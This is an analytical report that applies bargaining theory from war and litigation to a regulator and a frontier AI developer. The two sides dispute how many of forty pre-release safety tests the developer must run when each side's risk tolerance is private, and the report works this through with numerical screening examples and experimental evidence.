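# Enforcing frontier AI safety standards when the developer's risk tolerance is private information

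## The dispute, the parties and two kinds of risk tolerance

Frontier AI safety standards are requirements on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They may oblige a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft, or delay its release until certain checks are complete. A regulator can begin enforcing such a standard by stating its demands, hearing the developer's offer and bargaining. If bargaining fails, the two sides enter an enforcement contest of investigation, penalties, litigation and appeal, with costs for both and an uncertain outcome. How much each side will concede to avoid this contest depends on its risk tolerance, which it knows but the other side can only guess.

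Economists call knowledge of this sort private information. Most of the theory about its effect on bargaining comes from work on lawsuits and on crises between states. There seems to be no published model of a regulator and a frontier AI developer in exactly this position, so this report applies results from those other settings, some of which fit better than others.

Suppose a developer has finished training a new model, and a regulator wants outside experts to run forty tests on it before release. The tests check for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or computer break-ins. The developer wants to release soon and offers far fewer tests, saying its own staff have covered most of the list. The regulator believes the law entitles it to all forty, but the developer's lawyers disagree. The two sides can fight over the number or settle on one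 in between.

Real governments already negotiate with developers over this kind of access, though in recent cases the outcome depended largely on what the companies volunteered. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer (*The EU wants to regulate AI*). Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release on a voluntary basis. In September 2026 Mint relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them (*White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). The administration had dropped the request by mid-October, if the newspaper account in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI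 models, Telegraph says* (2026) is right. The important difference between the British institute and the regulator with the forty tests is that the regulator can start an enforcement contest when talks fail.

### Why both sides should prefer to settle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states keep fighting wars even though wars are costly. He accepted that a state may expect to gain more from a war than the war costs it. But whatever division of territory the war ends in, both states would have done better to agree on that division beforehand and keep what they spent on fighting. A good explanation of war therefore has to include what stopped them from agreeing, and Fearon thought that most of the familiar explanations leave this out.

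In his example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so neither should accept less than $30, and every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than a fight. In general, if side A wins with probability p and the two sides' costs are c_A and c_B (as fractions of the stake), risk-neutral parties both prefer any settlement that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. The width of this bargaining range equals the sum of the costs, so a more expensive fight leaves more room for a deal.

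The same argument applies to regulation, with forty tests in place of the $100. In a contest, the developer pays legal fees and loses months to delay, while the regulator uses staff and money that it could have spent on other companies. Some number of tests should leave both sides better off than a contest would.

Fearon's argument rests on three assumptions, which may not hold outside diplomacy. The first is that there is one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. If each side is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Such disagreement is more likely under a new AI statute with little case law. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, replies that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any difference must come from private information. This definition of rationality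 excludes lawyers who are overconfident in their client's case, but real disputes can involve them.

Fearon also assumes that the parties can divide the stake. A demand for forty tests is easy to divide. A demand to inspect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, is harder to divide because the developer either hands them over or doesn't. Fearon doubts that indivisible issues explain many wars, because states can link one issue to another or pay each other, as princes did when they bought and sold provinces. A regulator should not sell exemptions, but it can give up a test before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards.

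The remaining assumption is that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and here the developer's attitude to risk enters.

### Attitudes to risk

The standard account of choice under risk is expected utility theory. A gamble has several possible outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and its expected utility is the sum

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where u(x) is a number for how much the decision-maker values outcome x. She prefers the gamble with the higher sum. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, illustrates the possible attitudes with an even chance of winning or losing £5,000. A risk-neutral person does not care whether she takes this bet. A risk-averse person turns it down, and would still do so if the prize were slightly larger. A risk-seeking person (the literature on war says "risk-acceptant") takes it, even at slightly worse terms.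 The shape of u captures the difference: a straight line for risk neutrality, a curve that flattens as x grows for risk aversion, and a curve that steepens for risk acceptance.

A person's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure outcome they value exactly as much as the gamble. It equals the gamble's average payoff if the person is risk-neutral and is lower if they are risk-averse. The difference is the risk premium, which *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1964) relates to a measure of risk aversion. In a dispute, a party's reservation share is its certainty equivalent for the contest, which is the least it should accept in a settlement.

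Risk aversion makes settlement easier. Fearon points out that if both sides are risk-averse, a bargaining range exists even when fighting costs nothing, because each will give up something to avoid the gamble. Strong enough risk acceptance eliminates that range. Tarar (2022) notes in *Risk preferences, uncertainty, and war* that war then follows even between states that know everything about each other. Fearon thinks leaders who accept this much risk are rare and compares them to compulsive gamblers. It is less safe to assume such risk acceptance is rare among companies, because of limited liability.

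Expected utility theory has serious critics. Stefánsson reviews a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Someone who at every level of wealth refuses an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 must, to be consistent with the theory, also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum. No sensible person would refuse the second bet however large the prize. So if one enforcement contest is small relative to a company's total wealth, a flattening utility curve over wealth cannot plausibly explain why the company avoids court. A special dislike of losses or the position of its managers might explain it instead. For the bargaining, how cautious the developer is matters more than why, because the regulator wants to know what sure share the developer would accept instead of the contest.

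### What a party wants and what it believes

Expected utility theory separates how someone values the consequences from how likely she thinks the events are, while everyday talk of "risk tolerance" combines the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) represents the first with a utility function and the second with a separate probability function.

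A developer that resists external tests may think its model is harmless, or it may think harm is quite possible and accept the risk. One company might put the chance of a catastrophe from its model at 1 in 100,000 and refuse to release above 1 in 10,000. Another might put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and be willing to go as high as 1 in 100. Both would release, and both might ask for fewer tests. Good tests could change either company's estimate of the risk, but not how much risk it would accept.

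A developer's beliefs about its chances in the contest also need to be separated from its risk tolerance. Stefánsson contrasts roulette, where a gambler knows the odds, with a football match, where she has to estimate them from limited evidence about injuries and tempers. Litigation under a new law is much closer to the football match. A developer that seems fearless may like to gamble, or it may just think it has a strong case.

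### Court and catastrophe

In AI safety, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the safety policies that developers publish, uses "risk tolerance" to mean the maximum risk a company will accept in each domain, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity. This is tolerance for model risk, the possible harm from the developer's own systems, and has nothing to do with courts. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers in practice mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards, instead of stating likelihood and harm directly. Such a threshold combines a belief about how dangerous a model with that ability is and a decision about how much danger to accept.

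Tolerance for enforcement risk is the willingness to gamble on the outcome of an enforcement contest instead of accepting a guaranteed settlement. A company can have a high tolerance for one kind of risk and a low tolerance for the other. For example, a developer that is very worried about catastrophe may still be eager to litigate because it thinks the regulator's tests are useless and its own are good. Another developer may be careless about the risks of its models but very afraid of a public trial.

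The developer has reason to overstate its tolerance for legal risk and understate its tolerance for catastrophic risk. If it seems unafraid of court, the regulator will expect a long fight and concede more tests. The regulator also has less to fear from giving up each test if the developer seems careful about catastrophe. The regulator, too, gains by seeming eager to litigate, whether or not it is. Fearon puts great weight on incentives like these. He argues that lack of information cannot explain a war by itself, since states can talk to each other, and that talk fails to supply the information because states have an incentive to misrepresent it.

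The two kinds of risk tolerance also affect bargaining differently. Farmer and Pecorino (2010), in *Pretrial Bargaining with Asymmetric Information*, classify private information in lawsuits by whose payoff it affects. A plaintiff's risk preferences affect only the plaintiff's payoff from a trial, while the strength of the plaintiff's case affects both sides' payoffs. By this test, a developer's tolerance for enforcement risk is a matter of private values, because it changes what a judgment is worth to the developer but not what the regulator wins or loses.

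The developer's tolerance for model risk affects the regulator's payoff as well as the developer's, which makes their values interdependent. If the regulator loses in court and the developer releases the model after a handful of tests, the danger to the public depends on how much danger the developer was willing to accept. Technical secrets often make values interdependent too. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) lists datasets, model architectures, weights and training procedures among the things that providers know and regulators do not, and adds that the regulator carries the burden of proving non-compliance. Such secrets can decide who wins a contest, and hence what it is worth to both sides.

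### Whose tolerance?

The risk tolerance of a company or an agency is shorthand for what a group of people will decide, and those people have different things to lose. Shareholders who own parts of many companies can be close to risk-neutral about a single dispute, because each has little at stake in it. A chief executive whose job, reputation and savings all depend on one company has more reason to be cautious.

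Limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they put in, encourages risk-taking. Suppose a company with assets of 80 can either pay 60 now to settle or fight, with an even chance of owing nothing or owing 200. A company rich enough to pay in full would settle, because its expected loss from fighting is 100. This one can lose at most 80, so its expected loss from fighting is only 40, and it fights. Its owners may be risk-neutral and still choose to fight, because someone else bears the 120 the company cannot pay. A rich developer is far from this position when it faces an ordinary fine, but may not be when it weighs a catastrophe, where the damage could exceed any company's assets. Limited liability can therefore raise tolerance for model risk even where it has little effect on tolerance for enforcement risk.

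Fearon recognised that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He called such mechanisms "very important empirically" but set them aside so that he could treat each state as a single actor. The same problem arises in regulation. An executive may earn a bonus for an early release while shareholders would pay the penalty. An official spends public money on the lawsuit but takes personal blame if a model she let through causes a disaster. Political exposure can push an agency towards settlement, if it fears losing a landmark case, or towards a fight, if it fears looking soft. Treating the regulator as risk-neutral simplifies the analysis but is not a finding about how regulators behave.

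### The dispute in numbers

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real case. The forty tests together count as a stake of 1. The developer's share, y, is the fraction of the tests it avoids, so y = 0 means it completes all of them and y = 1 means it completes none. The regulator's share is 1 − y. This treats the tests as equally burdensome and equally useful, which real tests are not.

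Each side wins a contest with probability 0.5. The contest destroys a fraction k = 0.1 of the stake, because while it lasts, an early release loses some of its value to the developer and the checks lose some of their value to the public. The winner gets the remaining 0.9 of the stake and the loser gets nothing.

The developer's utility is y^ρ, where ρ (rho) expresses its attitude to risk: 1 is risk-neutral, anything below 1 risk-averse, anything above 1 risk-acceptant. Its expected utility from a contest is 0.5 × 0.9^ρ. The reservation share r is the sure share with that same utility, so r^ρ = 0.5 × 0.9^ρ, and therefore

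r = 0.5^(1/ρ) × 0.9.

The developer is one of two types. The "tolerant" type has ρ = 1 and the "cautious" type has ρ = 0.5.

| Party | ρ | Reservation share | In tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant developer | 1 | 0.45 | must avoid at least 18 of 40 |
| Cautious developer | 0.5 | 0.225 | must avoid at least 9 of 40 |
| Regulator, risk-neutral | – | 0.45 | will waive at most 22 of 40 |

If the developer is the tolerant type, both sides prefer any y between 0.45 and 0.55 to a contest. This range is 0.1 wide, which is exactly the amount the contest would destroy. If the developer is the cautious type, the range runs from 0.225 to 0.55. The additional 0.225 is the cautious developer's risk premium, since it would give up half of the contest's average value to avoid the gamble. A developer with ρ above about 1.41 would demand more than 0.55, so no y would be better than a contest for both sides,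 even if both were fully candid.

The same formula shows how easily a regulator can confuse risk tolerance with optimism. Suppose the cautious developer believes that it will win with probability 0.71 instead of 0.5. Its reservation share becomes 0.71² × 0.9, or about 0.45, the same as that of the tolerant type with even odds. Both reject any offer to waive fewer than 18 tests. Showing the optimistic developer the evidence might persuade it to accept less, but that wouldn't work on a developer that has even odds and is willing to gamble. Other traits can also look like risk tolerance from outside. Farmer and Pecorino describe a plaintiff who expects a $100,000 judgment and $30,000 in court costs. She should accept $70,000 but holds out for $90,000 because she wants fair treatment.

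A settlement at y = 0.5, with twenty tests waived, would suit the regulator and either type of developer, so not knowing the type does not by itself rule out that deal. But a regulator that thinks it probably faces the cautious type has a reason to offer much less than 0.5, and such an offer leads to a contest if the developer is tolerant. Farmer and Pecorino (1994) studied private risk preferences in lawsuits in *Pretrial negotiations with asymmetric information on risk preferences*. Tarar finds a corresponding trade-off between states, where uncertainty about how much risk an opponent will take can be enough to start a war.

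## How unknown risk tolerance leads to a contest

Waiving twenty of the forty tests would suit everyone, but the regulator may do better on average by waiving fewer and risking a contest, depending on how likely it thinks each type of developer is.

### One final offer

Suppose the regulator makes a single offer that ends the dispute if the developer accepts it and starts the contest if the developer refuses. The regulator is risk-neutral and knows everything about the developer except its type. It thinks the developer is tolerant with probability π and cautious with probability 1 − π. Economists call this screening, because the offer separates the types that accept it from those that prefer a contest. Fearon used a game of this form to explain wars, and *Settlement* (Daughety 1997) surveys many models of lawsuits with the same structure.

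The tolerant developer accepts any offer that waives at least 18 tests, and the cautious developer accepts any offer that waives at least 9. The regulator therefore has two offers worth considering. It can waive 18 tests, which both types accept, or 9, which only the cautious type accepts. Waiving more than 18 gives up tests without making acceptance more likely. Waiving a number in between, such as 12, also gives up tests unnecessarily, because the tolerant developer still refuses and the cautious one would have accepted 9. Waiving fewer than 9 makes a contest certain, which is worth only 0.45 to the regulator when it could have 0.55 without one.

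| Regulator's offer | Regulator's share if the developer is tolerant | Regulator's share if the developer is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Waive 18 tests (y = 0.45) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Waive 9 tests (y = 0.225) | 0.45 on average, from a contest | 0.775 |

The regulator's expected share from waiving 9 tests is

0.775(1 − π) + 0.45π = 0.775 − 0.325π,

which is more than 0.55 whenever π is below 0.225/0.325, or about 0.69. In terms of tests, the low offer gains the regulator nine tests against a cautious developer and costs it the value of four against a tolerant one. This is a good bet unless the tolerant type is more than 2.25 times as likely as the cautious type.

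If the two types are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.6125 to the regulator and the safe offer 0.55. So the regulator makes the low offer, and a contest follows half the time even though neither side has made a mistake. The regulator knows that a contest destroys a tenth of the stake and that it could avoid one by waiving nine more tests, but the low offer still leaves it better off on average, by the value of two and a half tests per dispute.

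A regulator that knew the developer's type would waive 18 tests for the tolerant type and 9 for the cautious type, and would get 0.6625 on average. Not knowing the type lowers the regulator's average payoff by 0.05. This equals the average loss from contests, which occur in half of disputes and destroy a tenth of the stake each time. The developer loses nothing in expectation. A tolerant developer values the contest at 0.45, the same as the settlement an informed regulator would have offered it.

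When π is above 0.69, the regulator plays it safe, and the cautious developer avoids 18 tests instead of the 9 it would avoid if the regulator knew its risk tolerance. Daughety and Reinganum (2014), in *Settlement and Trial*, call this kind of gain an information rent. It gives litigants a reason to conceal what they know, and here it gives a cautious developer a reason to appear more tolerant of risk than it is.

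A more destructive contest makes the regulator less willing to risk a low offer. If a contest destroys a fraction k of the stake, the regulator gains 0.25(1 − k) from the low offer when the developer is the cautious type and loses k when it is the tolerant type. If the two types are equally likely, the low offer has no expected benefit once k reaches 0.2. Daughety draws the same conclusion about lawsuits, where higher court costs encourage settlement. The regulator also gains little by separating developers that would accept nearly the same deal.

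Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, give a general formula for the threshold when one state does not know the other's cost of war. If the opponent's cost is either c_low or c_high and the state making the offer has cost c_S, it should make the low offer when the probability of facing the low-cost opponent is below

(c_high − c_low) / (c_high + c_S).

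The states in the model are all risk-neutral, but the formula gives the right answer for the forty tests if risk aversion is counted as an additional cost. A contest then costs the regulator 0.05, the tolerant developer 0.05, and the cautious developer 0.05 plus its risk premium of 0.225. The threshold is 0.225/0.325, or 0.69 again. When there is only one offer, it makes no difference to the regulator whether a developer is risk-averse or faces very high legal bills.

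In their 1994 article, Farmer and Pecorino applied screening to a lawsuit in which one litigant's attitude to risk is private. In a later paper, they report that trials occur in the 1994 model as long as they are not too costly for the parties, and that Swanson and Mason (1998) and Heyes, Rickman and Tzavara (2004) reached the same result. Several models of litigation therefore support the basic claim that private risk preferences alone can cause a costly contest. In all of them, the party that doesn't know the other's type makes the offer.

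Screening also affects which disputes reach court. In the models that Daughety surveys, plaintiffs with large damages tend to go to trial, while those with small damages tend to settle. When the private information is risk tolerance, the developers that go to court are the ones most willing to gamble, and they may not have the best legal arguments or the most dangerous models. A regulator that judged developers in general by those it faced in court would misjudge them, because the cautious ones would have settled.

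### How much risk the regulator will take

A more cautious regulator makes a more generous offer. Suppose it values a share s at √s, the same utility function as the cautious developer's. The safe offer is now worth √0.55 = 0.742 to it. The low offer is worth √0.775 = 0.880 if the developer accepts and 0.5 × √0.9 = 0.474 if there is a contest. The low offer is better when

0.880(1 − π) + 0.474π > 0.742,

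that is, when π is below about 0.34. With equally likely types, the regulator waives 18 tests and the contest disappears. The developer has not changed at all, and neither has the regulator's information about it.

In a general argument about crises between states, Tarar finds that even a small increase in either side's willingness to take risks makes war more likely. This holds even when both sides are risk-averse overall and there are still settlements that both prefer to war (the bargaining range). A state that makes an offer to an opponent of unknown type gambles on the opponent's answer as well as on war itself. If the state is slightly more willing to take risks, it will accept a slightly greater chance of refusal in return for better terms.

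With only two types of developer, the chance of a contest jumps from zero to π when the regulator changes its offer. A continuous range of types shows Tarar's effect better. Suppose the developer's reservation share is equally likely to be any value from 0.225 to 0.45. An offer y in this range satisfies the developer with probability (y − 0.225)/0.225, and a risk-neutral regulator gets 0.55 − y more from an acceptance than from a contest. The regulator's expected gain over a contest is the product of these two, which is largest at y = 0.3875, halfway between 0.225 and 0.55. So the regulator waives between 15 and 16 tests, and the developer refuses 28% of the time.

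The table below repeats both calculations for regulators with utility s^a, where the exponent a has the same meaning as ρ for the developer.

| Regulator's exponent a | Two types: low offer is better when π is below | Many types: chance of a contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (risk-averse) | 0.34 | 0% |
| 0.9 (slightly risk-averse) | 0.62 | 20% |
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 0.69 | 28% |
| 1.1 (slightly risk-acceptant) | 0.77 | 35% |

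The chance of a contest rises from 20% to 35%, even though the difference between 0.9 and 1.1 is small and the two sides in every row could find a settlement that both prefer to a contest. An official who takes the blame for losing a landmark case may behave like the regulator in the top row. An official who gets the credit for a big victory, but has moved to another job by the time of a defeat, may behave like the regulator in the bottom row.

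In the two-type example, the effect of greater risk tolerance on the developer's side depends on whether both types become bolder or only the cautious one does. If both exponents rise by a tenth (from 1 to 1.1 and from 0.5 to 0.55), the regulator's threshold rises from 0.69 to 0.76, so contests occur over a wider range of beliefs, as in Tarar's result. If only the cautious type's exponent rises, from 0.5 to 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.62, because the types are more alike and the regulator has less to gain from a low offer.

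Tarar's other result is that not knowing an opponent's attitude to risk can by itself cause war. This is the closest result in the literature on war to the dispute over the forty tests. How often contests happen depends on beliefs and stakes that nobody has measured for AI regulators and developers.

### Who makes the offer

Now suppose the developer makes the only offer and knows that the regulator is risk-neutral. The developer asks the regulator to waive 22 tests. This leaves the regulator with 0.45, as much as it expects from a contest, so it agrees. Both types of developer make this request, because each prefers 0.55 to a contest and the regulator would refuse to waive more tests, so a contest never occurs.

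The regulator still doesn't know the developer's type, but this no longer matters, because it only has to compare the offer with what a contest is worth to itself. That value is 0.45 whatever the developer's risk tolerance. In their 2010 paper, Farmer and Pecorino prove that this holds for any private information that affects only its holder's payoff. They credit Andrew Daughety with noticing it for risk preferences ten years earlier, in a discussion without formal proofs.

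The result is specific to private values. Suppose instead that the regulator knows the developer is risk-neutral, but only the developer knows whether its case has a 0.5 or 0.7 chance of winning. If the case is weaker, a contest is worth 0.45 to each side. If it is stronger, a contest is worth 0.63 to the developer and 0.27 to the regulator. A developer with the stronger case would like to ask for 0.73, which leaves the regulator its 0.27. But if the regulator always agreed to this, a developer with the weaker case would ask for 0.73 too.

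The regulator can discourage the bluff only by sometimes refusing. A developer with the weaker case can have 0.55 for certain by being honest. If the regulator refuses the larger demand with probability r, bluffing does not pay as long as

0.55 ≥ 0.73(1 − r) + 0.45r,

which requires r to be at least 0.64. So a developer with a good case ends up in a contest nearly two times in three, even though it makes the offer and is telling the truth. Daughety works through the same logic for a plaintiff who knows her own damages. In his version, too, refusals become more frequent as the types grow further apart and less frequent as court costs rise.

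Real developers have private information about both their willingness to litigate and the strength of their case. Letting the developer make the offer removes the contests that arise because the regulator doesn't know how willing the developer is to litigate, but not those that arise from uncertainty about the strength of its case.

Letting the developer make the offer also leaves the regulator worse off. If the types are equally likely, a risk-neutral regulator expects 0.6125 when it makes the offer and 0.45 when the developer does. It would lose the equivalent of six and a half tests to prevent an average waste equivalent to two. A regulator that cares about how much testing gets done would rather make the offer itself and accept a contest half the time. Someone who cares only about avoiding waste would prefer the developer to make the offer.

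The peaceful outcome also requires that the developer know how much risk the regulator will take. Suppose the developer doesn't know, and believes that the regulator is risk-neutral with probability q and otherwise has the square-root utility of the cautious regulator above. A cautious regulator would settle for as few as 9 tests. The developer can therefore ask the regulator to waive 22 tests, which either type would accept, or 31, which only a cautious one would accept. The developer now faces the same choice the regulator faced earlier, with the same numbers. A tolerant developer asks for 31 if q is below 0.69, and a cautious developer does so only if q is below 0.34.

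If π and q are both 0.5, a tolerant developer gambles and a cautious one doesn't. A contest happens when a tolerant developer meets a risk-neutral regulator, which is a quarter of the time. If the regulator makes the offer, the same pairs end up in a contest, so the chance is still a quarter. Farmer and Pecorino confirm that with private information on both sides, disputes can occur whoever makes the offer. The offer may reveal the type of the party making it, but the other side has no use for that information because its own payoff from a contest doesn't depend on it. This makes the problem much easier to solve than one where the parties have private information about the case itself.

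The chances in the example are equal because each side has the same two possible types. In *Settlement Negotiations with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, Daughety and Reinganum (1994) studied litigants who each know something about the case that the other does not. They found that how often cases go to trial generally depends on who makes the offer, even in a model that treats the plaintiff and the defendant very much alike. If the regulator and the developer are uncertain about each other's evidence as well as each other's risk tolerance, a rule about who makes the final offer could change how often they fight.

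Farmer and Pecorino list other private traits that work the same way as risk preferences. One is litigiousness, which they treat as a low perceived cost of going to court. Another is self-serving bias, the tendency to read the facts of a dispute in one's own favour.

Farmer and Pecorino also consider private information that affects only the other side's payoff. For example, a defendant may know how hard it would be for the plaintiff to collect an award, and they cite data from Mexican labour courts, where many awards go unpaid. In their model, such information never prevents a settlement, whoever makes the offer. This result would not apply to a developer that knows how hard it would be for the regulator to check that court-ordered tests had been done properly. A developer that can get away with sloppy tests gains from doing so, so the information would affect both sides' payoffs.

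### If the parties can keep talking

All of this relies on the strong assumption that a refusal leads straight to a contest. When the developer turns down an offer to waive 9 tests, the regulator learns that the developer is the tolerant type. Both sides would then prefer any deal that waives between 18 and 22 tests to a contest, so the regulator has an obvious reason to make another offer.

But if the developer expects another offer, the cautious type will refuse the low one too. Suppose waiting for the next round reduces the developer's utility from a settlement by 5%, and the next offer will waive 18 tests. The cautious developer then accepts an offer y today only if √y is at least 0.95 × √0.45, so y must be at least 0.41. The regulator has to waive about 16 tests instead of 9. Most of its gain from screening depends on a credible threat that the low offer is final.

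Leventoğlu and Tarar use this kind of reasoning to challenge the standard account of how private information leads to war. They find it odd that in almost every model the opponent either accepts the opening offer or goes to war. Real crises often involve several rounds of bargaining. In the Agadir crisis of 1911, Germany first demanded all of the French Congo in exchange for accepting a French protectorate over Morocco, then settled for much less without a war.

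Leventoğlu and Tarar trace the problem to a rule in a well-known model by the political scientist Robert Powell. Both states can make offers, but a state can go to war only in a round when the other side has made the offer. A dissatisfied state (one that prefers war to the status quo) therefore can't back its own offers with an immediate threat of war. The best it can get from a counteroffer is what it could have had from war, and it has to wait a round to get it. So it never makes one, and fights if the opening offer is too low. Leventoğlu and Tarar change the rule so that either state can fight in any round. The dissatisfied state can then back its counteroffers with an immediate threat, and in some equilibria (combinations of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own) it answers a low offer with a counteroffer and the states avoid war.

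These peaceful equilibria require the developer to be patient. Suppose it cannot release its model during the talks, and let δ (delta) be the fraction of a settlement's value that remains for the developer if the settlement comes one round later. If the tolerant developer expects to get 0.55 in the next round, waiting is worth 0.55δ, compared with 0.45 for a contest now, so it will wait if δ is above about 0.82. If it expects 0.5, δ has to be above 0.9. In that case, a developer that loses a tenth of its release's value with each round of talks is close to preferring court, even if it thinks the regulator will eventually be reasonable.

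Leventoğlu and Tarar mention several causes of impatience, including leaders who may soon lose power, slow communications and opponents who grow stronger during talks. For a developer, the equivalents might be a chief executive under pressure from the board, or a rival about to release a similar model. If the law lets the developer release its model during talks, the regulator is the impatient side, because each week of talks is another week in which the public uses a model that no outsider has tested. Leventoğlu and Tarar suggest that mediators could help by encouraging counteroffers and shortening the time between rounds. A regulator could do both through its own procedures.

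Even when the dissatisfied side is patient, Leventoğlu and Tarar find that equilibria in which a low offer leads to war still exist alongside peaceful ones. They think the peaceful ones are more plausible, because a patient state goes to war over a low offer only if it expects to get none of the savings from peace in later rounds. But when the side making the opening offer thinks a highly resolved opponent is unlikely, it does better in the equilibrium with a risk of war, so neither outcome is best for everyone. In their model, states are risk-neutral and uncertain about costs, so the extension to private risk tolerance is plausible but unproven.

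Research on lawsuits gives more support to the single-offer model. *Litigation and Pretrial Negotiation Under Incomplete Information* (Wang, Kim and Yi, 1994) models a plaintiff and a defendant who alternate offers with no time limit. The defendant goes first, and the plaintiff has private information and can go to court. The model has a unique equilibrium, and Daughety describes its outcome as consistent with the game in which the defendant makes just one offer. He also discusses a 1992 model by Kathryn Spier with a fixed deadline, in which all the bargaining takes place in the last period if negotiating is free.

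These models reach different conclusions because they assume different bargaining rules, and the rules for AI enforcement are mostly undecided. Leventoğlu and Tarar's diagnosis of Powell suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on what the developer can hope to gain from its own counteroffer. Deadlines also matter. If a statute requires the regulator to decide by a certain date, the last offer before that date resembles the single offer in the screening model, and weeks of earlier talks may change little. If the regulator can reopen talks at any time, the low offer is a weaker threat and delay becomes the more likely problem.

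The parties may also have options between a settlement and a full contest. Schram's *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* studies crises in which states can use costly measures short of war, such as sanctions, airstrikes or cyberattacks. It identifies conditions under which a state that is privately more willing to fight is less likely to end up at war, the opposite of the usual finding. Regulators also have lesser measures, such as formal warnings and demands for documents. In the example of the forty tests, the boldest developers are the ones that end up in court, but this may not hold when both sides can apply lesser forms of pressure.

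### Evidence from experiments

The screening model assumes that cautious bargainers settle for less, as the main game-theoretic models of bargaining predict. Those models make an exception when the agreement is itself a lottery that could turn out worse than no agreement. A risk-averse bargainer then needs better terms to accept the risk, so caution is no longer a disadvantage. Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) tested these predictions in three experiments, reported in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, and the results supported them.

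Murnighan and colleagues thought, however, that for the sums of money they used, risk aversion might have a smaller effect than the focal points in earlier experiments. A focal point is a solution that stands out, such as an equal division, and bargainers are drawn to it even when theory gives it no special status. In the dispute over the forty tests, the obvious focal point is twenty, which the regulator and both types of developer prefer to a contest. If officials and executives are as drawn to equal divisions as the people in these experiments were, they will fight less often than the screening model predicts.

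In another bargaining experiment, *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014), two players negotiated a fixed payment to one of them, and the other received whatever was left of a random sum. The player who bore the risk did not do badly, contrary to what one might expect. Here the risk was in the agreement, as in the exception that Murnighan and colleagues tested. A settlement between a regulator and a developer can be risky in the same way, for instance if the regulator waives tests in exchange for monitoring after release and nobody knows what the monitoring will find. The side that carries this risk may be able to ask for something in return.

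The model also assumes that a cautious developer accepts any offer that is at least as good as its certainty equivalent. Experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses, cast doubt on this. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but Farmer and Pecorino see convincing evidence that, in some circumstances, people also want fair treatment. They suspect that disputes persist in these experiments because a proposer cannot see how much the other player cares about fairness and sometimes offers too little.

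Such refusals could change the regulator's decision. If the types are equally likely, the low offer is the better choice only if the developer accepts it at least 31% of the time. In the basic model, the developer accepts it 50% of the time. But if about four in ten cautious developers refused out of anger at being asked to run 31 tests, the regulator would do better to make the safe offer, which waives 18 tests and avoids the contest. A regulator that relied on the basic model would still make the low offer and end up in court more often than it expected.

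*Prospect theory, fairness, and the escalation of conflict at negotiation impasse* (Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti, 2019) reports an experiment closer to an enforcement contest. When negotiations broke down, the disadvantaged player could escalate. Escalation cost both players money, and a random draw decided who won. Players escalated more often when the outcomes of escalation were riskier. A risk-averse player should escalate less often in that case, because a riskier contest is worth less to them.

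The experimenters explain this by combining a dislike of unequal outcomes with prospect theory, which says that people tend to avoid risk when they are ahead and seek it when they are behind. A player who is already worse off will gamble to catch up. If companies behave like this, the offer itself can change the developer's tolerance for enforcement risk, so the regulator is not just guessing a fixed trait. A company that would have calmly accepted 18 waived tests might see itself as the loser when offered 9, and gamble.

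Lawyers and economists often blame trials on mutual optimism, where both sides in a lawsuit overestimate their chances of winning. *Mutual Optimism and Risk Preferences in Litigation* considers litigants who don't know how risk-averse their opponent is, and also offers prospect theory as a possible foundation for the mutual optimism account. Boldness and overconfidence may therefore have a common source, which makes them even harder for the regulator to tell apart.

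Experiments also show how hard it is to get bargainers to be honest about what they would accept. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes 2004 work by Parco and Rapoport in which players received a bonus designed to make truthful offers worthwhile. Players reached agreement more often, but the increase was much smaller than theory predicted. Parco and Rapoport concluded that, at least in the short term, no bonus of reasonable cost could overcome the players' inclination to misrepresent their valuations.

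The people in these experiments bargained for themselves over sums small enough for experimenters to pay. A frontier developer has lawyers, a board and much more time to think, which might make it less prone to anger and better at bluffing. Evidence from real disputes is harder to obtain, because researchers seldom see the offers that parties refused or what each side knew. Daughety cites a 1991 study in which Henry Farber and Michelle White used a hospital's records and found that private information affected how often and how quickly cases settled. But the private information in a hospital's lawsuits is probably largely about what happened to the patient, which affects what both sides can expect from a trial. The study is therefore weaker evidence about risk tolerance, where the private information matters only to the party that has it.

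## When any bargaining procedure can avoid a contest

If the outcome depends so much on the bargaining rules, a better procedure might let a regulator and a developer settle every time. Studying procedures one at a time can't rule this out, because somebody can always think of another.

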